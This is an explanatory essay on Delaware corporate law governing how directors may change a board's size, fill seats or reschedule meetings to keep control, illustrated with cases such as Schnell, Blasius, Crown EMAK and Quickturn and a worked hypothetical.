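# Corporate law limits on changing a board's size and membership to keep control

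## How a corporate board is chosen, and how changing its size changes who controls it

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its board of directors makes its decisions by majority vote. The directors usually pick the chief executive, and they approve the largest transactions, so whoever can count on most of the board's votes controls the company. In an ordinary company, the stockholders, who own its shares, elect the directors. But the directors have considerable power over how that election works, often including the power to change the number of seats. Corporate law limits how far they may use that power to keep themselves or their allies in office.

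In the United States, the rules for choosing a board and changing its size come mostly from the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware.

### The rules and who can change them

The rules come in three layers. The Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), a statute, ranks highest. The company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, comes next, and the founders file it with the state. The bylaws rank below the charter and hold working details, such as when the annual meeting takes place and how a stockholder nominates a candidate. A bylaw may not contradict the charter or the statute.

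Control depends most on who can amend the charter and the bylaws. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the directors of a stock company must first adopt a resolution proposing a charter amendment. Holders of a majority of the voting stock must then approve it, with some exceptions, such as a change of name. Neither side can normally change the charter alone. Bylaws are easier to change. Stockholders can amend them, and under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter the directors can too, if the charter gives them that power.

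The bylaws, which are easier to change than the charter, usually set the board's size. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the bylaws fix the number of directors, or the way of setting it, unless the charter fixes the number. A board that can amend the bylaws can therefore often change its own size in one meeting, without stockholder approval.

Stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting. The default rules, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, are one vote per share and election by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. Instead of attending, a stockholder can authorise someone else to vote the shares. This authorisation is called a proxy, and a campaign to collect proxies for a rival slate of candidates is called a proxy contest. Between elections, the directors in office fill any empty seats,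 including ones they have just created, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

A nonstock corporation, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, has no authority to issue stock and so has no stockholders. It has members instead, with whatever voting rights its charter or bylaws provide. If those documents do not define the membership, then under the Delaware Code the members are the people entitled to elect the board. These can be the directors themselves, who then choose their own successors. A majority of all the directors can amend the charter without any further vote, unless the charter requires one.

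A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, does have stockholders and does seek profit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter obliges its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company materially affects and against a public benefit that the charter names. This widens what the directors must consider, but gives the public no vote. Elections run under the same rules as in any other stock corporation. (In either kind of stock company the charter can reserve the election of particular directors to one class of stock.)

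### Why an election is not a business decision

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they act. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves. A charter can excuse directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not the duty of loyalty.

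Disputes about these duties go to the Court of Chancery, a trial court that sits without a jury and whose decisions can be appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court. According to Delaware Courts, the Court of Chancery has seven judges, who develop the state's case law on corporations. As a court of equity, it applies judge-made principles of fairness as well as the statute. According to Delaware Courts' *Jurisdiction of the Court of Chancery*, its equity powers still match those the English chancery court had before American independence.

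Under the business judgment rule, judges defer to directors on most decisions. If directors close a factory and the closure turns out to be a costly mistake, a judge will not ask whether it was wise, as long as the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves and acted honestly. The rule might seem to cover a decision to add two directors as well, since that is also a decision about how to run the company.

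Chancellor William Allen explained why it sometimes does not in *Blasius v. Atlas*, a 1988 opinion available in Open Casebook's *The Problem of Incumbent Control*. He argued in part that directors' power over vast amounts of other people's property is legitimate because the owners elected them. Stockholders who dislike the results can generally protect themselves only by selling their shares or voting the directors out. The factory closure leaves them both options, but a board that blocks the vote takes away the second.

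Allen's other argument concerns authority. Directors use the corporation's power over its property when they close a factory, or even when they have the company buy back its own shares to fend off a takeover. But when they act mainly to defeat a vote, they are deciding how to divide power between themselves and the stockholders. In that situation the directors are the stockholders' agents, and Allen held that an agent, even an honest and competent one, should not have the final word on how much authority the principal keeps.

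Allen acknowledged that many people had long seen stockholder voting as mostly ritual, and on that view little is lost when a board interferes with it. He replied that the theory behind directors' power depends on the vote whether or not the vote does much in practice. That may not satisfy someone who doubts the theory. The argument from authority seems stronger because it does not depend on stockholders voting wisely or often.

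### From three of five to three of seven

A hypothetical company has five directors. Its board is classified, or staggered, which means that the seats are divided into classes and only one class is up for election each year. Three seats are up this May and the other two next May. Investors who think the managers are doing badly nominate three candidates, and by April it is clear that all three will win. With three of the five votes, the new directors could replace the chief executive the day after the May meeting.

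In April the incumbents meet and amend the bylaws to raise the number of directors from five to seven. They put both new seats in the class that is not up for election until next year, and appoint two friends to fill them. The May meeting goes ahead on schedule and the votes are counted fairly. The challengers win every seat on the ballot, which gives them three of seven. If the other four directors vote together, the challengers lose every contested vote 4–3. The challengers also cannot hold a valid meeting by themselves, because the default quorum is a majority of all the directors, which has risen from three to four.

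Nobody has thrown out a ballot or removed a director. The challengers' share of the board has simply gone from 60% to about 43%.

In general, suppose a board has *n* seats, the challengers are about to hold *k* of them, and the incumbents add *m* seats and fill them with allies. The incumbents' side will have *n* − *k* + *m* votes against *k*, so it keeps a majority whenever *m* is greater than 2*k* − *n*. In the example, 2*k* − *n* is 1, so one new seat would produce a 3–3 deadlock and two would give the incumbents control. If the challengers could take four of the five seats, the incumbents would need four new seats.

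The staggered terms protect the two friends for a year. If every seat came up every year, they would face the voters in May along with everyone else, and a majority able to win three seats could probably win all seven. Under the Delaware Code, appointees to a classified board serve until the next election of their class. Stockholders can normally remove directors on such a board only for cause, which roughly means serious misconduct.

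The stockholders could respond by amending the bylaws themselves to create still more seats, if the charter does not cap the number. To do this before the next annual meeting, they would have to act by written consent or at a special meeting, and it may be that only the board can call one. The challengers can try again next May, when four seats come up for election, but a year is a long delay in a fight for control, and the incumbents run the company until then.

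In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc*, Chief Justice Seitz (2023) of the Delaware Supreme Court described how Liquid Audio's directors responded when they saw that a challenger's nominees were likely to win board seats. They expanded their staggered board from five members to seven and filled the new seats. The court struck down the expansion in 2003.

### Other moves

Adding seats is only one way for incumbents to hold on.

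- They can remove seats, as the directors did in *Pell v. Kill* (2016) when they cut the number up for election from three to one ahead of a proxy contest.
- They can move the meeting, either forward, so that challengers have less time to campaign (as in *Schnell v. Chris-Craft*, 1971), or back, once it looks as if the challengers have the votes.
- They can fill a vacancy with an ally, or leave it open so that no opponent sits there.
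- They can issue new votes to a friend, as when the directors of UIP, a real-estate services company, sold stock to a long-time employee and so reduced Marion Coster's half of the company to a third.
- They can seek to stagger the directors' terms, so that challengers need two elections to win a majority, although after the company's initial bylaws this takes a charter provision or a bylaw that the stockholders adopt.
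- They can change who is eligible to serve, or what a stockholder must disclose in order to nominate someone.

### Ordinary reasons, and bad challengers

All of these moves can have legitimate reasons. A company entering a new business may want a director who knows it. Directors die or resign, and a board may reasonably decide that it works better with fewer people. Allen thought that the two men the Atlas board added in *Blasius* were sensible choices, and that adding them would have been clearly appropriate in other circumstances. He also noted that directors have no general obligation to stop managing the company while someone campaigns against them. This seems right, because otherwise any investor could stop a board from acting by starting a campaign.

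Challengers are not always benign, either. *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech Inc* (Seitz, 2024) describes a campaign to replace the directors of AIM, a small drug company, by a group that had included two felons convicted of crimes such as wire fraud and insider trading. One of them had drafted a nomination notice that left out his own involvement. AIM's directors had good reason to want to know who was behind the nominations. In 2022 they rejected one of the group's notices under bylaws already in force. The Court of Chancery refused to order the nominees onto the ballot because too many facts about the group's disclosures were in dispute.

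Nearly every incumbent board can persuade itself, sometimes sincerely, that its challengers would do harm. Delaware judges therefore do not let directors justify interfering with an election on the ground that they are better judges than the stockholders of who should run the company. The directors must show a more specific danger. UIP's directors showed that the court-appointed custodian Coster was seeking could have triggered termination rights in contracts the business depended on, and the courts let their stock sale stand.

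Timing is useful evidence of why a board changed its size. Judges say a board acts on a "clear day" when no contest for control is in sight. A board that expands from five to seven directors on a clear day probably does so because it wants seven directors. A board that expands three weeks before losing an election may have the same reason, but will find it harder to prove.

### Power and fairness

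A court reviewing any of these changes must decide both whether the statute, charter and bylaws gave the directors the legal power to make the change and whether the directors used that power fairly. The second is a separate question of equity, and a board can lose on it even if it followed every written rule.

*Kellner* shows that a bylaw can be valid but unenforceable. After the 2022 fight, AIM's directors adopted much more demanding rules for nominations and used them to reject a new slate. To decide whether each challenged bylaw was valid, Seitz asked whether it was consistent with the charter and the law and dealt with a proper subject. Only one failed, because the court found it unintelligible. *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Standards Applicable To Advance Notice Bylaws*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, puts the provision's length at 1,099 words. The other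 bylaws were valid, but AIM could not enforce them because its directors had adopted the new rules mainly to interfere with the nominations.

The same distinction applies to the invented company. The incumbents could expand the board from five seats to seven only if the charter let the bylaws set the number of seats, let directors amend those bylaws, and did not reserve new seats for stockholders to fill. If the charter met all three conditions, the expansion is formally lawful, and the remaining question is why they did it in April. If the charter had fixed the board at five, the expansion would be void whatever their reasons.

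## First check: did the statute, charter and bylaws allow the change?

The question of legal power is the easiest to answer because it requires only the documents and a record of who voted, not a judgment about what the directors were thinking. The usual order is to check the DGCL first, then the charter, the bylaws, and the minutes of the meeting at which the board acted.

### Who sets the number of directors

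Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, the number of directors is by default "fixed by, or in the manner provided in, the bylaws". If the charter fixes the number instead, only a charter amendment can change it. The statute sets few other limits on size. A board needs at least one member, and its members must be human beings.

The words "in the manner provided in" allow the bylaws to omit the number of directors and let the board choose it. In practice, companies set board size in four main ways.

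| Where the number stands | Who can change it | Vote needed | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number in the charter | Directors and stockholders together | A board resolution, then a majority of all the outstanding voting stock | High: one extra director takes a stockholder vote, even if nobody objects |
| A range in the charter | Inside the range, whoever the charter or bylaws name; outside it, directors and stockholders together | Inside, a bylaw amendment or board resolution; outside, the charter vote | Low until the board reaches a limit |
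| A number in the bylaws | Stockholders, and also directors if the charter lets them amend bylaws | By default, a majority of the shares, or of the directors, present at a valid meeting | Low if directors can amend; otherwise each change waits for the stockholders |
| A board resolution | Directors | By default, a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting | Almost none |

Fixing the board's size in the charter protects both the directors and the stockholders of a stock company, because either group can block a change. It gives much less protection in a nonstock corporation, where the board can usually amend the charter alone.

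A charter range works because section 109(b) bars bylaws that are inconsistent with the charter. It helps against board-packing only if it has an upper limit. The charter in *Centaur Partners, IV v. National Intergroup, Inc* (Justice Walsh, 1990) required at least three directors and set no maximum. In the earlier example, the incumbents on a five-seat board lost three seats and needed two new ones to keep control. A ceiling of six would have let them add only one, leaving a 3–3 deadlock.

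When the bylaws set the number of directors, stockholders and directors may both be able to change it. Under section 109(a) of the Delaware Code, a charter that lets the directors amend bylaws does not take away or limit the stockholders' power to do so. The stockholders could therefore fix the board at five, and the directors could then raise it to seven. Section 216 bars directors from undoing a stockholder-adopted bylaw that sets the vote needed to elect directors, but it does not cover bylaws on board size.

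A board resolution is the most convenient method and gives stockholders the least protection. Stockholders who dislike the number must first amend the bylaw that lets the directors choose it, and if the charter gives the directors that choice, stockholders cannot take it away by amending the bylaws. Resolutions can also be poorly recorded. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (2020), the directors of a small defence company had decided in 2012 to cut the board from six seats to three. The minutes of the meeting were never signed, and eight years later Vice Chancellor Laster noted that the number of seats was still arguably in dispute.

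The number of votes needed also depends on the exact wording of the voting rule. By default, a majority of the seats makes a quorum and a majority of the directors present decides. On a nine-seat board, five directors can meet and three can pass a resolution. Unless the charter forbids it, the bylaws can lower the quorum to a third, so that three directors can meet and two can decide. National Intergroup's bylaws required a majority of the entire board to change the number of directors, which on a nine-seat board means five votes however many directors attend.

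### What it takes to amend the charter

Under section 242, a charter amendment needs the votes of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, so a share that isn't voted has the same effect as a vote against. Suppose a company has 100 voting shares, the owners of 60 attend the meeting, and they vote 45 to 15 in favour. That is enough to pass a bylaw amendment under the default rule, which requires a majority of the shares present, but a charter amendment would need at least 51 votes. Even after a successful vote, the directors can abandon a charter amendment before it takes effect if their original resolution reserved that right.

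Some amendments need a second vote by one class of stock alone. Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code gives a class its own vote on an amendment that would change its "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse, even if its shares normally have no vote.

The Delaware Supreme Court (2024) read those words narrowly in a case about Fox Corporation, whose Class A stock normally has no vote. In 2022 Fox's board proposed a charter amendment to protect officers from damages for breaching the duty of care. The court held that the ability to sue over such breaches was an attribute of the stock but not one of the Class A stock's powers, preferences or special rights. An amendment can therefore leave a class worse off without entitling it to a separate vote. A right to elect particular directors is much closer to what section 242(b)(2) protects, because the charter gives that right to one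 class and withholds it from the others.

(A new version of section 242 took effect on August 1, 2026. It added a paragraph about votes on the number of authorised shares and left the rules described here unchanged.)

A charter can also require a larger vote than the DGCL does, from the stockholders, from one class or from the directors. Under section 242(b)(4), only that larger vote can change or remove the requirement. If a charter requires 80% of the stock to change the size of the board, holders of 51% cannot first reduce the 80% to a bare majority and then change the size. Section 242 does not require 80% approval to adopt such a rule, so adopting it is easier than removing it.

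The statute protects the clause that requires the higher vote, which may not be the clause that sets the board's size. Drafters therefore list the provisions they want the higher vote to cover. One charter, in an opinion published by Delaware Courts, requires two-thirds of the voting power to amend any of four named articles or the article containing the requirement.

*Centaur* shows how a court reads such a clause, and that challengers sometimes want a larger board. Centaur, an investment partnership, and its allies held 16.53% of National Intergroup, a Pittsburgh drug distributor, and wanted the company to sell all or much of its assets. National had nine directors in three classes, so normally only about a third of the seats would be up for election at an annual meeting. Centaur proposed a bylaw enlarging the board to 15, which would have let it elect eight directors, a majority, in 1990.

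National's charter required an 80% vote to amend its article on the board "or any similar provision" in the bylaws. Centaur argued that only the part of the bylaw dividing directors into classes was similar, so a bare majority could change the number of directors. Walsh started from a presumption in Centaur's favour, that majority rule applies unless a clause letting a minority block the majority is clear and unambiguous. But he found this clause clear. The charter article and the bylaw covered the same subject, and National's stockholders had adopted both in 1984 after reading proxy materials that listed discouraging unfriendly takeovers as one of the purposes.

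Walsh added that Centaur's bylaw would have been void even with enough votes, because it conflicted with the directors' power under the charter to fix the number. This reasoning is harder to follow, because the charter only referred to the bylaws, and a bylaw gave the directors the power to set the number. The conflict is clearer in a sentence of Centaur's proposal that would have barred the directors from ever changing the number from 15.

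Section 242(b)(4) does not protect a supermajority requirement that appears only in the bylaws. Quimbee's case summary *Frankino v. Gleason* describes a board that amended its company's bylaws, without asking the stockholders, to require an 80% vote to change the article on board size. Frankino, who held 55% of the shares, first deleted the 80% requirement, which was in a different article. He then enlarged the board from six to 13 and filled the seven new seats, all by written consent, and asked the Court of Chancery to confirm the result. Anyone relying on such a bylaw should at least check whether it also requires the higher vote for its own amendment or repeal.

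A bylaw can also conflict with the statute by requiring too high a vote. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017) describes *Frechter v. Zier*, in which Vice Chancellor Glasscock struck down a Nutrisystem bylaw that let stockholders remove directors only by a supermajority vote, because section 141(k) requires only a simple majority.

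### Who fills the seats

A board may have the power to create a seat but not to fill it, or the reverse. By default, section 223 of the Delaware Code lets the directors in office fill empty seats, even if too few remain for a quorum. A single remaining director can fill seats alone. A director who resigns with effect from a future date can normally help choose the replacement, so a departing majority can pick its own successors.

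Stockholders have some protection when a depleted board fills its own seats. If the directors in office make up half or less of the whole board, holders of at least 10% of the voting stock can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election for the seats. The court counts the seats as they stood before any enlargement. If no directors are left, any officer or stockholder can call a special meeting under the charter or bylaws, or ask the court to order an election.

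A director left without a quorum can do almost nothing except fill vacant seats, as George Farley of Applied Energetics discovered. By early 2016 the company had no business left and less than $100,000 in cash. Its other remaining director resigned that February, leaving Farley alone on a three-seat board. He asked at least half a dozen people to join, but all declined. He then signed written consents issuing himself 25 million shares, and set himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Two law firms worked on the paperwork, and neither questioned his authority to act alone.

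Laster held that Farley could not act alone as the board. The board had three seats and needed two directors for a quorum, so Farley could not hold a valid meeting by himself. His lawyers pointed out that section 141(f) lets a board act without a meeting if all its members consent in writing, and that Farley was its only member. Laster replied that written consent replaces the meeting but not the quorum requirement. Otherwise, section 223 would not need to specifically allow a sole remaining director to fill vacancies, because that director could already take any board action by written consent.

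The lawyers also argued that the company had silently amended its bylaws, so that the board now had one seat or a lower quorum. Delaware judges accept that a long and uniform practice can amend a bylaw. But only people with the power to amend the bylaws formally can amend them by conduct, and Farley, without a quorum, had no such power. The stockholders also could not have agreed to a new custom in so short a time. Farley signed the first consent five days after becoming the only director, and the last was dated 39 days after that.

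Laster's reading seems right on the text, though it produces an odd result. Farley could not pay himself a salary, issue a share or cut the board to one seat. But if one friend had said yes, he could have appointed that friend by himself, and the two of them would then have been a quorum with power to do all three, subject to review for fairness. When resignations leave a board short, the order of events therefore matters a good deal: the remaining directors have to fill enough seats for a quorum before they do anything else. (Farley's share issue was not beyond rescue. The company itself had the power to issue stock, and Laster left open whether the court should validate the issue after the fact under section 205.)

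### Seats that belong to one class of stock

Investors often want the charter to reserve one or more seats for their class of stock, because a large investor may have too few votes to win a seat in a general election. By default, the directors elected by a class fill any vacancy in that class's seats, and only holders of that class can vote to remove one of its directors without cause.

A class of shareholders with the right to elect two directors has less voting power on the board as the board grows, even though it still elects the two it was promised. Two directors are a majority on a board of three, but they have only 40% of the votes on a board of five, about 29% on a board of seven and about 22% on a board of nine.

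The class may have no vote on the enlargement either. If the bylaws or a board resolution set the board's size, enlarging it requires no charter amendment, so section 242(b)(2) doesn't apply. If the charter sets the size, the class can argue that enlarging the board harms its special right, but the company will answer that the right to elect two directors is unchanged. The class would do better to insist from the start on a fixed board size or a charter clause that requires its consent to any increase. A stockholder agreement can give a similar veto, and section 122(18) of the DGCL now authorises many contracts of that kind.

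A class of stock with the right to elect a majority of the board keeps that majority when the board grows. On a board of *n* seats, the class elects the smallest whole number of directors greater than *n*/2, such as three of five, four of seven or five of nine. If the board adds two seats, the class fills one of them. The Class T stock held by Anthropic's Trust carries this type of right.

Such a right can still fail to give the class control. If a board grows from five to seven and the general stockholders' new seat is filled before the class's new seat, the sitting directors are split 3–3 until the class or its directors fill the other. A charter can also give some directors more than one vote each, so a class that elects most of the directors might hold only a minority of the votes. And if the charter requires two-thirds of the directors to approve a decision, a bare majority is not enough.

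Some charters partly protect a stockholder's share of board seats if the board expands. The holder of EMAK Worldwide's preferred stock could elect two directors, plus a third if the board grew beyond eight. The holder would therefore elect 25% of a board of eight and 33% of a board of nine, but only 23% of a board of 13.

### Why a board cannot shrink below its sitting directors

In *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz*, Justice Holland (2010) described how Crown, which held EMAK's preferred stock, tried in December 2009 to turn its two board seats into a majority by eliminating other seats. EMAK's board had seven seats, two of them vacant. A rival group that included director Donald Kurz was collecting written consents to remove two directors and fill three seats with its own candidates.

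Crown could not vote in the general election of directors, so it could not vote to remove the directors the other stockholders had elected. It had 27.6% of the votes on everything else, including bylaw amendments. With support from EMAK's management and one large institution, it reached a majority and delivered consents for a bylaw that cut the board to three, which would have given Crown's two directors control. A second new bylaw required the chief executive to call a special meeting at which the common stockholders would elect one director to succeed all the directors they had elected before.

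The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that EMAK's stockholders, including Crown, could change the size of the board by amending the bylaws. But it held these amendments void because they would have left too few seats for the five directors in office. Under section 141(b), a director's term ends when a successor is elected and qualified, or when the director resigns or is removed, but not when the director's seat is eliminated.

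The surplus directors could not stay on without seats either. EMAK would then have had five directors under a bylaw that allowed three, and the quorum rules would no longer have made sense. The Court of Chancery had given the example of a board cut from 12 seats to three while all 12 directors stayed. If the quorum were the statutory minimum of a third of the seats, one of the 12 directors could hold a valid meeting alone.

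The plan for a special meeting failed because stockholders elect successors at annual meetings. Between those meetings they can remove directors and fill empty seats, but they cannot end a director's term early by electing a successor.

The lawful sequence was to remove the unwanted directors, then reduce the number of seats, and then fill any that were still vacant. Crown could not take the first step because it had no vote on removing those directors. The decision kept it from removing them by reducing the number of seats instead, although the same stockholders could have reduced the board at the next annual meeting, when the directors' terms ran out.

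Kurz's side also failed a formal check. Three days before the deadline, it was 116,325 votes short. Kurz paid a former employee, Peter Boutros, $225,000 for his shares, roughly $1.50 each when the market price was about $0.95, and obtained his votes as part of the deal. An agreement barred any transfer of most of those shares before March 2011. The court held that the sale broke the agreement and that the votes did not count, which left Kurz's group without enough votes to elect its candidates. The court also rejected a separate claim that Kurz had improperly bought votes.

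### Limits on what the next board can do

A board that expects to lose an election may try to restrict its successors instead of keeping them out. Justice Holland (1998) considered such an attempt in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*. Mentor Graphics had offered $12.125 a share, about 50% above the market price, for Quickturn, which made equipment for testing chip designs. Quickturn had a poison pill, a plan that lets other stockholders buy shares cheaply if a hostile bidder takes too large a stake, making the bid ruinously expensive. Directors can cancel a pill, so Mentor planned to replace Quickturn's eight directors with people who might do so.

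Quickturn's directors responded by amending the bylaws so that a special meeting requested by stockholders would take place 90 to 100 days after the company validated the request. They also changed the pill so that a newly elected board could not cancel it for six months if doing so would help whoever had backed the new directors' election. Together the measures would have delayed Mentor by about nine months.

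The Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw, and Mentor did not appeal that part. The court struck down the six-month restriction as an excessive response to Mentor's bid. The Delaware Supreme Court also held the restriction invalid, but did not decide whether it was excessive. Under section 141(a), the board manages the company unless the DGCL or the charter provides otherwise. Quickturn's charter did not limit the board's authority, so the old directors could not limit the new directors' authority by changing the pill.

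Taken literally, this would forbid many ordinary contracts. A ten-year lease also limits what the next board can do, and nobody thinks a lease has to be in the charter. Holland seems to rely on the subject of the restriction, the directors' power to negotiate a sale of the company, which he called an area of fundamental importance to the stockholders. He did not say how important a subject has to be for the rule to apply.

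The size of the board would probably qualify. Suppose the incumbents expand a board from five seats to seven and also resolve that no later board may return to five for two years. They may have had the power to add the seats, but the two-year restriction would conflict with *Quickturn* unless it were in the charter.

### A checklist, with an invented clause

Suppose a company's charter contains this article:

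> The board shall have five to nine directors, and a majority of the whole board shall set the exact number by resolution. The holders of Series A stock shall elect two directors. All voting stockholders, voting together, shall elect the rest. Amending this article requires 75% of the voting power.

The company has seven directors, all with one-year terms, and two of them hold the Series A seats. The board wants to expand to nine now and perhaps to 11 later.

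1. Which document controls the number? The charter sets a range and leaves the choice within it to the directors. They can go to nine by resolution, but 11 takes a charter amendment. A stockholder bylaw fixing the board at seven would conflict with the charter and be void.
2. Did enough directors vote for it? A majority of the whole board means four of seven. If five directors attend and three vote yes, the resolution fails, although it would have passed under the statutory default. If resignations had left only three directors, they would have to fill at least one vacancy before they could enlarge the board.
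3. Who fills the new seats? The article gives no rule, so the next place to look is the bylaws. If they have none either, section 223 lets a majority of the directors in office choose both people.
4. Does a class of stock get its own vote? The Series A share of the board falls from 29% to 22%. But the expansion to nine does not amend the charter, so the Series A holders get no class vote. They could at least argue for one on the move to 11.
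5. What does the higher vote cover? The directors must propose the move to 11, and holders of 75% of the voting power must then approve it. A simple majority cannot lower the 75% first, because section 242(b)(4) protects it.
6. Does the change end anyone's term or bind a later board? Going up to nine does neither. Cutting the board from nine to five while nine directors are in office would be void under *Crown EMAK*, but the board could time the cut for the annual meeting, when all nine terms end and the stockholders would elect five people.

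## Second check: was the purpose to block a vote? Schnell and Blasius

A board that had the legal power to change its size can still lose in court because of why it made the change. According to *The Equity in Corporate Law* (Gold and Smith, 2025), Delaware judges first read the statute closely and literally to decide whether the directors had the power, and only then consider whether they used it fairly. The law professor Adolf Berle wrote in 1931 that corporate action must be "twice tested", first by technical rules and then by equitable ones like those that bind a trustee. Delaware judges usually cite *Schnell*, decided 40 years later, for this principle.

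### A meeting moved from January to December

The bylaws of Chris-Craft Industries set the annual meeting for the second Tuesday in January, which in 1972 fell on January 11. Some stockholders thought the business was stagnating and wanted new directors. On October 16, 1971, they filed notice of a proxy contest with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies.

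The directors met two days later. *Lerman v. Diagnostic Data, Inc* (Brown, 1980) reports that they amended the bylaws to allow the meeting on any day from December 1 to January 31, picked December 8, and chose a comparatively remote site in upstate New York. A fairly new section of the DGCL allowed the change of date. The directors also hired two firms to collect proxies and resisted giving the challengers a list of stockholders, which a campaign needs to reach the voters.

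The challengers learned of the new date unofficially on October 27, which left them six weeks to campaign instead of almost eleven. The SEC still had to clear their materials. They sued on November 1.

Vice Chancellor Marvel of the Court of Chancery rejected the directors' business reasons and found that they had moved the meeting to shorten the campaign. He still let the December date stand because the challengers had spent months negotiating instead of acting, and because he gave more weight to the directors' technical compliance with the law.

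The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision by two votes to one. Justice Herrmann, writing for the majority, read Marvel's findings to mean that the directors had used the corporate machinery to keep themselves in office by obstructing a legitimate contest. The directors argued that they had complied strictly with the statute, but Herrmann answered that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". The court restored the January date. Chief Justice Wolcott dissented because he thought the challengers had sued too late.

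Herrmann's reasoning relied partly on what challengers can fairly expect. They plan their campaign around the meeting date in the bylaws, and they shouldn't have to guess that the directors will move it earlier. He distinguished a 1957 case in which challengers unsuccessfully asked a court to postpone a properly called meeting to give them more time to campaign, and he agreed with that result. In Schnell, the court therefore protected the time that Chris-Craft's bylaws had already given the challengers, but it would not have given them more just because they were in a contest.

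### What *Schnell* leaves vague

Herrmann wrote a short opinion under time pressure. He did not define "inequitable", say which side must prove the directors' purpose, or explain what to do when directors have both good and bad motives. Open Casebook asks law students whether the basis for the decision constrains the court at all or lets it do whatever it wants.

Gold and Smith partly defend the vagueness of *Schnell*. They argue that judges can read the corporate statute literally because equity lets them catch people who exploit its wording. They quote Leo Strine, a Court of Chancery judge who later became Delaware's chief justice, as saying that without *Schnell* the state could not responsibly give directors such wide powers. A precise list of forbidden moves would also show a board's lawyers how to design one that isn't on it. But the vagueness makes it harder for honest directors to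 know in advance what they may do.

Nine years after *Schnell*, *Lerman* raised the unsettled question of whether directors have to intend to obstruct the vote. In April 1980, the directors of Diagnostic Data knew that Henry Lerman's group planned a proxy contest. They replaced the fixed June meeting date with one they could choose themselves, and required challengers to submit details of their nominees at least 70 days before the meeting. On August 1 they set the meeting for October 3, which was 63 days away, so anyone who had not already submitted nominees could no longer do so.

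The directors had a decent explanation. They had started revising the bylaws before they knew of the challenge, had sent Lerman's lawyer the 70-day rule and had given him three months to comply. They also did not know he had tried to send the nominations, because his office had posted the envelope without a stamp. Brown nevertheless treated the effect as decisive, "whether designedly inequitable or not". The effect was harsher than at Chris-Craft, where the challengers could still campaign, because Lerman's candidates could not stand for election.

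Later judges did not settle on one reading of *Lerman*. In *Blasius*, Chancellor Allen cited it in a footnote as a case about directors who intended to thwart a challenge, and later in the same opinion as an example of an unintended breach of the duty of loyalty. The directors in *Blasius* intended to block a vote because they sincerely believed that the challengers would ruin the company.

### Eight new seats, then six

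Atlas Corporation had sold three of its five divisions and was becoming a gold-mining company. Two investors, Michael Lubin and Warren Delano, controlled Blasius Industries, which had raised $60 million through junk bonds and used part of it to buy 9.1% of Atlas. Lubin and Delano wanted Atlas to sell assets, borrow heavily and pay its stockholders at least $35 million in cash, plus $125 million in debt securities linked to the price of gold. Atlas's managers were hostile even before they heard the plan, and on October 30, 1987, the chief executive wrote in his diary that "we must dilute these people down".

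Atlas had seven directors with staggered terms, and its charter allowed up to 15. On December 30 Blasius Industries delivered a written consent, the form stockholders use to act without a meeting. If holders of a majority of the stock signed it, the consent would enlarge the board to 15 and elect eight new directors. Blasius's nominees would then outnumber the incumbents 8–7 without anyone removing a director.

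The directors held an emergency telephone meeting the next day. They raised the number of seats from seven to nine and filled both new ones, so the charter allowed only six more.

| Incumbents and their appointees | Seats left under the limit of 15 | Best result for Blasius |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 8 of 15, a majority |
| 8 | 7 | 7 of 15 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 of 15 |

One new director would have been enough to deny Blasius a majority. With the second, the incumbents would keep control even if one of their nine directors sided with the challengers. Blasius would now also have to win an annual election before it could control the board.

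Atlas's directors said they had planned to enlarge the board anyway. Allen checked this claim against the dates. The chief executive, Weaver, had sounded out one of the two appointees, a mining economist named Winters, in 1986. He then did nothing further until December 2, 1987, the day Blasius presented its plan. On December 24 he proposed appointing Winters at the regular board meeting on January 6, but did not mention the other eventual appointee, Atlas's finance chief.

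When the consent arrived, Weaver and the company's lawyer decided that the appointments could not wait a week for the scheduled meeting on January 6. Nobody thought Blasius could collect enough consents by then, but the lawyer was afraid that a judge would forbid the expansion before the board could make it. Allen concluded that the directors had acted mainly to stop a majority of the stockholders from electing eight new directors. His method, which works for most sudden expansions, is to compare what the directors had planned before the challenge with what they did after it, and ask why the next scheduled meeting was too late.

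### Why good faith was not enough

Allen also found that the directors had not acted selfishly and had reasonably feared that Blasius's plan would do great harm. He was inclined to think the plan unsound himself. Goldman Sachs told the board on January 6 that Atlas would be unable to repay the new debt and could go bankrupt. It also said that the debt securities promised to stockholders might be worth only 20% to 30% of their face value.

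This finding was generous, because Goldman did not report until six days after the board expanded, and the directors had not discussed the merits of the plan at the emergency meeting. Allen acknowledged that the evidence of their deeper motives was less clear than the evidence that they wanted to block the vote. He also said that a judge's finding of good faith will nearly always be debatable, which is a reason not to let an election depend on it.

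*Schnell* did not settle the case, because the directors had not acted to keep their jobs. Allen had to decide whether directors may block a vote when they sincerely believe that doing so is for the stockholders' own good. He wrote that corporate law "does not create Platonic masters" and held that directors generally may not block the vote, because their authority comes from it.

Atlas's directors could resist the plan by spending company money to tell stockholders what was wrong with it. Allen had no objection to that, because the stockholders would still decide. But by filling the new seats themselves, the directors made the decision for them. Allen set aside the board's expansion as an unintended violation of the duty of loyalty.

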